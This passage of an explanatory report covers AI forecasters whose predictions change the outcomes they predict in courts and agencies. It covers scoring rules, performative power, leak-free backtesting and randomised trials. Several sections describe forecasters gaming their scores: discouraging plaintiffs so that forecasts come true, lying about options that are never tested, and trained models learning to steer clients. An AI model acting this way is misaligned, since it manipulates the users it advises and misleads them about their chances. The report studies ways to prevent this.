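Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the error, the first part of the formula. The forecasts of 10% and 80% would then both score zero, so the forecaster would no longer gain by discouraging plaintiffs, but wouldn't gain by encouraging them either.

Nobody can observe the true chance in a single case, so this method needs groups of comparable cases. If the groups are too broad, a forecaster who only knows the base rate gets a perfect score. There might be enough comparable disability claims to use this method, but there are too few comparable major Supreme Court cases.

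### Scoring forecasters against each other

It would be more informative to give the plaintiff *conditional forecasts*, such as a 10% chance of winning if they neglect the claim and an 80% chance if they pursue it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the plaintiff's choice, both numbers can be correct whatever the plaintiff decides. The plaintiff also learns that the extra work would raise the chance of winning by 70 percentage points.

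When a forecaster predicts how several options would turn out, only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. Suppose a lawyer can make one of two arguments, which would succeed 50% and 25% of the time. An honest forecaster would lead the lawyer to choose the first and would have an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says the first argument has only a 20% chance, but is honest about the second, would lead the lawyer to choose the second and would have a better expected score, about 0.19. The lie would go undiscovered because the lawyer never tries the first argument. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

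Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the rivals' average score from each forecaster's own. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the lawyer towards an easy prediction, because that improves everyone's score equally. Suppose a second forecaster honestly gives the first argument a 50% chance, and the lawyer believes the more optimistic forecast for each argument. The lawyer chooses the first argument, and the liar's expected score is 0.09 worse than the honest rival's. Hudson proved that with this setup, the client picks the best option whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of direct competition works.

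The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the idea on small models, with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes to predict. Models trained to compete became more accurate, and the simulated client's results kept improving. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer, and the client's results stopped improving. Models did about as well when competing against copies of themselves as against versions that gave different forecasts. These results are encouraging, but the experiments differ greatly from a court, where rival tools have different data and their users want different outcomes.

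### Forecasts that nobody reads

A simpler idea is to hide some forecasts and score only those. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes this for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, a random event hides an answer from the users, and an automated system later scores that answer against what happened. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

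Suppose that without a forecast, half of the plaintiffs in the earlier example pursue their claims and half neglect them. Their average chance of winning is 45%, so the best forecast is 45% whatever readers of the published forecasts do, and the forecaster can't improve its score by causing claims to fail.

A forecast of 45% may be wrong once plaintiffs read it. It estimates what would happen without the forecast, but some users need to know what will happen now that it has been published. For warnings, being wrong in this way is often an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that forecasts of future risks ought to be self-negating. The USPTO's search tool gives patent applicants warnings of this kind.

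Hiding forecasts has drawbacks. A vendor that hides 1% of its forecasts in 5,000 cases can score only those 50, and the people in those cases go without forecasts that might have helped them. Hiding one forecast doesn't undo the effects of the others. If an agency has changed its rules because of a forecasting tool, the new rules apply to every applicant, including those whose forecasts are hidden. Still, randomly hidden forecasts would also be useful in field trials, because they show what happens without the tool.

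### Adding the value of the outcome

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) suggest including the desired result in the objective. American schools use forecasts to find and help pupils who may not graduate. If the help works, a pupil with a low forecast graduates and the forecast looks wrong. A score based only on squared error counts this as a failure, while one based only on graduation ignores accuracy. Schools presumably want both accurate forecasts and more pupils graduating.

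In the claim example, one could add the plaintiff's chance of losing, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the Brier score. The forecast of 10% then scores $0.09+0.9w$, and the forecast of 80% scores $0.16+0.2w$. If $w$ is above 0.1, the forecaster gets a better score by saying 80%.

Kim and Perdomo's method trains one model of how outcomes depend on both the person and the forecast or decision that person receives. Users don't have to choose a weight in advance, because they can work out the best policy for many objectives without retraining. The training data have to come from people who received decisions at random. Like Perdomo's calibration proof, the method doesn't cover people who change their features in response.

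Deciding what counts as a good outcome is harder. Nearly everyone wants pupils to graduate, but plaintiffs and defendants want opposite rulings. An insurer that bought the tool would want it rewarded when plaintiffs lose. Rewarding drug approvals would encourage companies to submit more drugs, including ones that don't work. A forecaster rewarded heavily enough for plaintiffs' wins might also exaggerate their chances to keep them motivated.

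Boeken and colleagues offer a partial solution for conditional forecasts. They reward the forecaster mainly for how well the client's choice turns out and add a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is always smaller than the difference in value between the best option and the next best, the forecaster has no reason to recommend a worse one. This method requires knowing what the client values and roughly how much the options differ in value. It also serves only the client, so a court or agency would still have to decide whose interests its forecaster should serve. For most lawsuits, it seems better to give the parties honest conditional forecasts and let them decide what they want.

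### Can one forecaster move an institution?

A forecaster can end a claim without influencing the court, by persuading the plaintiff to drop it. Forecasts can therefore affect outcomes even where a single forecaster rarely sways the institution, as is probably true of the Supreme Court.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, provide a way to measure this. A forecaster's *performative power* is the largest average change it could cause in a group of people by changing its forecasts:

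$$P=\sup_{f}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the group, $z(u)$ is a person's current data, such as whether that person wins, and $z_f(u)$ is what that data would be under a different forecasting model $f$. The distance "dist" measures the change that matters, and "sup" gives the largest effect across models.

The size of a forecast's effect depends heavily on which group is measured. Suppose a vendor advises 5% of the plaintiffs with the claim in the example and tells each of them that the chance of winning is 80%. If it told them 10% instead, its clients' win rate would fall by 70 points, but the win rate of all such plaintiffs would fall by only 3.5 points. A judge might not notice the change, although it would be very important to the clients.

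Hardt and colleagues proved that a forecaster's performative power, its ability to change people's behavior, limits how much it can gain by steering the outcomes it predicts. A forecaster with very little power can do almost as well by learning from current data, so a small forecaster has little to gain from steering across the whole population. But a vendor's accuracy record usually covers only its own clients, over whom its power may be large. That record may also be a poor guide to how well its forecasts would work for anyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a worst case in which the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population makes them fail.

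Researchers can estimate performative power without fully knowing how people react, because the effect of any one change gives a lower limit on that power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an estimate for Google. In an online experiment, consistently moving the top search result down cut its clicks by as much as 66%. Combined with assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from, this result suggests that Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for a court or agency forecaster.

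Competition can reduce performative power. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms offering equally good services are enough to reduce it to zero, because people can switch. But disability claimants and banks can't switch to another agency's model or stress test.

Competition also helps less if competitors use the same model. Suppose 20 vendors each advise a different 5% of plaintiffs. If one vendor switches its forecast from 80% to 10%, the overall win rate falls by 3.5 points. If all 20 get their forecasts from the same language model and an update makes the same switch, the win rate falls by 70 points. Hardt and colleagues show that colluding firms can have as much power as a monopoly. A shared model could have a similar effect without any agreement between the vendors.

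There is no good evidence yet on how often legal products share a model or make the same mistakes. If they do, plaintiffs who ask for a second opinion will get the same 10% forecast, and the results will seem to confirm it.

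## How to test an AI forecaster in an institution that reacts

Before an agency or law firm relies on an AI forecaster, it needs to know how well the system predicts future decisions. The easiest way to find out is a *backtest*, in which the system forecasts old cases as if they were still pending. A backtest is quick because the answers already exist, but a language model can find those answers in several ways.

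### How a model can know the answer

The model's training data may include the ruling or a later article that mentions it. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, so researchers often test a model only on later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that these dates are unreliable. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked it when President Biden had met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November meeting in October. Testing a model only on events after its release date is safer.

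A model that can search the web can find the outcome more easily. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) used search results that the researchers began saving in September 2026, from four commercial search services, for 150 open prediction-market questions. After the questions settled, the researchers reran the searches for 60 of them. Three of the services could filter out pages published after the forecast date, but their filtered results still practically revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. One reason is that websites rewrite pages, such as match previews, without changing the date. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with the leakiest results, far better than the market's, but 0.224 with results saved before the outcome. A court's web page for an old case could leak the ruling in the same way if staff added it later.

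The choice of test cases can also reveal the answer. If someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the model can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and 10% in another had this flaw. Similarly, if a backtest contains only lawsuits with a judgment, the forecaster can infer that none of them settled.

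A model may also copy people's forecasts. In December 2025, a model with web access could have found the market odds on the tariff case and repeated them, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence of its own forecasting ability. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the market price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on that price.

A high score can also come from one lucky bet. More than 1,000 importers' refund suits depended on the tariff ruling, so a forecaster certain that the government would lose would have been right about all of them. In a contest among many forecasters, someone who gambles like this has a better chance of finishing first than someone who gives honest probabilities. The remedy is to test over several periods in which different big events decide the results.

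Paleka and colleagues showed that these flaws could have inflated results, but did not prove that they had inflated any particular one. Judgments also leak their outcomes, a problem that *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines in British employment cases. If waiting for new rulings is impractical, a careful backtest can remove some of the leaks. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) makes a new forecast at each filing in a lawsuit, using only what a litigant could have known that day. It calculates judges' and law firms' records only from cases that ended before the lawsuit began, and it tests the model on cases later than those in its training data.

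### Sealed forecasts of undecided cases

Paleka and colleagues' gold standard is to forecast events that haven't happened yet and score the forecasts afterward. For a court, the tester could choose cases by a fixed rule, such as every appeal argued in March, so that nobody can leave out awkward cases. The tester would fix the model version, instructions and search tools, then record a dated probability for each possible ending, including settlement. The tester would keep the forecasts secret until the cases end, but can publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the forecasts but would no longer match if anyone changed them.

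The question has to specify exactly what counts as the outcome. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) includes a forecast dated September 24, 2026, about the drug company Mirum's application to the FDA. The question was which decision would be public by 10:30 the next evening, shortly before the FDA's target date. The AI system started from the year's approval rate of about 85% and lowered it to 59% for this drug. Because the question depended on what was public as well as what the FDA decided, the system also had to estimate how quickly a rejection would be disclosed. It gave 35% to 60% as a reasonable range for the chance that a rejection would become public in time.

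A test should score each type of case separately, because a single average could hide a real talent for spotting the rare appeal that succeeds. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the questions have an even chance of a yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate for the even ones has a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even ones does better overall, with a score of about 0.10.

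The test should also cover the whole system, including its search service, because the search results a model receives can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. In Tao and colleagues' study, switching the search service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by 0.027. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing such systems with strong methods that don't use a language model. In some cases, removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

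### AI forecasters and human experts in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions about the news and economic data. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. In summer 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.122 on ForecastBench, against 0.096 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to Lee, Yang and colleagues' *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

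But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, although the company sells human forecasts and has a financial interest in the answer.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or "bots", during the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best bots' combined score against the professionals. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

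| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain the last two gaps. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus put its margin of error at −4.9 to 2.4. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

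General-purpose models with simpler tools are further behind. Tao and colleagues gave four of them the same search results, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, against 0.176 for market prices. The models did almost as well as the market on ordinary sports bets, but much worse on questions about things like album sales and awards. Before Norway's central bank raised its interest rate in September 2026, all four models lowered their estimated probability of a rise as they read about falling inflation, while the market's estimate went up.

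We can learn little about legal forecasting from these results. Metaculus asks some legal questions but gives no separate score for them. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, about half of its questions concerned security and defense, and law was not one of its categories. The best evidence on legal forecasting still comes from studies of the Supreme Court. Stiglitz tested a model on rulings that were already public, and Stillwell and Harrington found that the usual scores made the models look better than they were.

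It is also unclear how well AI systems make conditional forecasts, such as a plaintiff's chance of winning with and without an expert witness. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in late 2025 they were significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now testing them on a computer strategy game, because the researchers can replay a game with one change and see its effect, which nobody can do with a lawsuit.

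### Releasing half of the forecasts

A sealed forecast can't affect the decision because nobody sees it beforehand, so a sealed test measures forecasting without feedback. Suppose applicants with a forecast of 40% succeed 40% of the time when it is sealed, but 55% of the time when they read it and add evidence. Testing more sealed cases would not reveal that change.

An agency can measure the effect of releasing forecasts with the design suggested for the USPTO's search pilot. It makes a forecast for every case but shows it to the parties in only a random half, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the effects of seeing the forecast. These are invented results for an agency with 2,000 applications.

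| | Forecast hidden | Forecast released |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average forecast of approval | 60% | 60% |
| Rewritten before a decision | 100 | 300 |
| Withdrawn | 50 | 200 |
| Approved | 600 | 620 |
| Approved share of decided applications | 63% | 78% |
| Approved share of all applications | 60% | 62% |

The right comparison counts everyone in the original groups. On that basis, the approval rate was two percentage points higher with released forecasts, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among decided applications alone, the difference is about 14 points, but most of that is a selection effect, because many applicants with released forecasts withdrew. Withdrawals and rewriting increased by far more than chance would explain. In a civil court, the researchers would also count settlements and the amounts paid.

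The hidden forecasts also let researchers compare hidden and released cases that had the same forecast. Suppose releasing forecasts lowers the success rate from 20% to 12% among applicants with a 20% forecast, because some give up, and raises it from 80% to 88% among those with an 80% forecast. If the two groups are the same size, the overall approval rate doesn't change, and the forecasts would seem to have no effect. Comparing hidden and released cases at each forecast level would show both effects.

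### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in approvals from 60% to 70%. They usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group then needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

cases. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For this example,

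$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.21)}{0.01}\approx 350.$$

Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases. A rise from 60% to 65% requires about 1,470 in each group. The study needs just as many if releasing forecasts raises approvals by ten points among people who read them but only half of recipients do, because the average rise is then five points. Leaving out the recipients who didn't read their forecasts would bias the comparison, because those who did may also prepare better applications.

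The Supreme Court would need about 13 years to hear arguments in 700 cases. The Social Security Administration flags 700 disability claims in less than two days, so a test there could detect much smaller effects, including differences between offices.

### Offices, learning and fairness

The calculation assumes that releasing a forecast affects only the case it concerns. But a lawyer with clients in both groups might see one client's forecast and change the other's filing, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. A judge who sees forecasts in half the cases may start to think differently about the rest.

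One solution is to randomise whole law firms, judges or offices, but this takes more cases than randomising individual cases, because cases in the same office tend to end in similar ways. If each office handles $m$ cases and a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between offices, the trial needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many cases. With 50 cases per office and $\rho=0.05$, it needs 3.45 times as many, or about 1,220 cases from 25 offices in each group.

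Researchers can also measure how far the effects of forecasts spread. They could release no forecasts in some offices and half of the forecasts in others. If applicants whose forecasts stay hidden in the second group of offices get different results from applicants in the first group, the likely cause is the forecasts that other people saw. This comparison wouldn't reveal a change in national rules, which affects every office at once.

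Early results may understate the effect of the forecasts. Few lawyers may trust the tool in the first month, but a year later lawyers may be drafting their filings with its forecasts in mind. The test therefore has to run long enough for people to learn how to use the tool, and the researchers should report results separately for each period of a few months. If the developer changes the model partway through, they should also report results for the old and new versions separately.

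For lawsuits, researchers also have to decide who sees the forecast. A forecast that both sides see may lead to a fair settlement, while one that only an insurer sees may help the insurer make low offers. Testing both arrangements requires a third group and therefore more cases.

Although withholding a useful forecast may also be unfair to the people who don't get it, nobody knows whether it is useful until someone has tested it, and a forecast of 10% could persuade a person with a winnable claim to give up. If an agency can't offer forecasts to everyone at first, a lottery is a fair way to choose who gets them. The agency can add offices in random order until all have the tool, and decide in advance to stop if one group is clearly doing worse. But once every office has the tool, no comparison group is left for measuring its later effects.

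### A trial with judges

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or require cash bail. Court staff used software called the Public Safety Assessment to calculate each person's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. They gave the judge the scores only if the case number was even.

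The preliminary data covered the first arrests of 1,891 people. Showing judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. The data suggested, but did not establish, that the scores made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky. By the sample-size formula, a trial that splits 1,891 cases into two equal groups can reliably detect a change of about six percentage points, so this one could have missed a smaller effect.

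The software forecast defendants' conduct, not the judge's decision. A judge could learn something new about a defendant from such a score, but might not from a forecast of the judge's own ruling. The scores also went to the judge rather than to parties who could respond by settling or redrafting. For both reasons, the trial's results are a poor guide to the effects of forecasting court rulings. Another court could still copy the method, which needs only a case number and staff who follow the rule.

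The trial also shows why researchers have to record decisions as well as the events being forecast. Someone in jail can't skip a court date, so if high scores led judges to detain more people, fewer people with high scores would miss court, and the scores would seem too high.

### What past records can show

Many institutions have already used forecasts for years without a trial. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when their records can still reveal a forecast's effect. The quantity they want is

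$$\mathcal{M}(x,\hat{y})=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\mid X=x,\;\text{do}(\hat{Y}=\hat{y})\right],$$

the average outcome $Y$ for cases with features $x$ if someone set the forecast to $\hat{y}$. The "do" means that the forecast is set from outside, whatever the model would have predicted.

A forecast's effect on the outcome is hard to measure because an ordinary model gives identical cases identical forecasts. If every case of a certain kind got a forecast of 30%, the records don't show what would have happened at 60%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the effect can't in general be recovered from such a model's records, but they found three situations in which it can.

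**Random variation.** Some systems add random noise to their forecasts, for example to protect privacy, so similar cases get different forecasts. Comparing those cases shows how the forecast affects the decision, but only over the range of forecasts they received. A language model may create this variation by accident, because it can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice.

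When a system uses a cutoff to turn a score into a yes-or-no flag, as the disability fast track does, researchers can compare claims just above the cutoff with claims just below it. To apply the result to claims far from the cutoff, they have to assume that the flag raises every claim's chance of approval by the same amount.

**Forecasts with a more complicated pattern than the cases.** Suppose a case's chance of success would rise linearly with its strength $x$, from 0 to 1, if there were no forecast. If the forecast is $x^2$ and the success rate is $0.6x+0.3x^2$, the curved part must come from the forecast, so each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the success rate. If the forecast were $x$ and the success rate $0.9x$, nobody could tell how much came from the forecast. This method seems risky for courts because nobody knows whether the effect of strength would be linear without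 the forecast.

All three methods need a record of the forecast for each case. Without one, an institution may also be surprised by case outcomes after it replaces its model. Suppose each extra percentage point in a forecast raises the chance of success by 0.2 points, and the new model's forecast for some case is 30 points higher than the old one's. An estimate of the chance of success based on the old records will be six points too low.

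Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume, as Kim and Perdomo do, that forecasts don't change the features of cases. They tested the methods on census data with simulated reactions to forecasts. Including the old forecasts in the data helped predict outcomes under a new model when the forecasts' effect on outcomes was recoverable, but made the predictions worse when it wasn't. A trial is the better option for researchers who can run one.

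### What a deployer should report

Before release, the organization deploying a forecaster should publish the kind of check that Pre/Dicta's accuracy claim needed. The check should compare the Brier score and calibration of sealed forecasts with the base rate for each type of case and, if possible, with lawyers or a market. The organization should also report the number of forecasts, the model's version and release date, and what the system could search.

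After release, it should report the same scores for the forecasts that people saw, along with the results of the randomised comparison. The results should cover rewritten filings, withdrawals, settlements, changes of court, time to a decision and final outcomes, each with a margin of error. It should also give separate figures for low and high forecasts and for people with and without lawyers, and log every change to the model or to the institution's rules.

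The deployer should track two groups of cases in which nobody saw a forecast. The first group comes from offices where the system shows some forecasts and hides others. The accuracy of the hidden forecasts shows whether the system still works without feedback. The second group comes from offices where nobody saw any forecasts. If outcomes in the first group diverge from those in the second, the forecasts are probably affecting people who never saw them. If outcomes change in both groups, the deployer should check for new rules, new kinds of case or a change in who applies.
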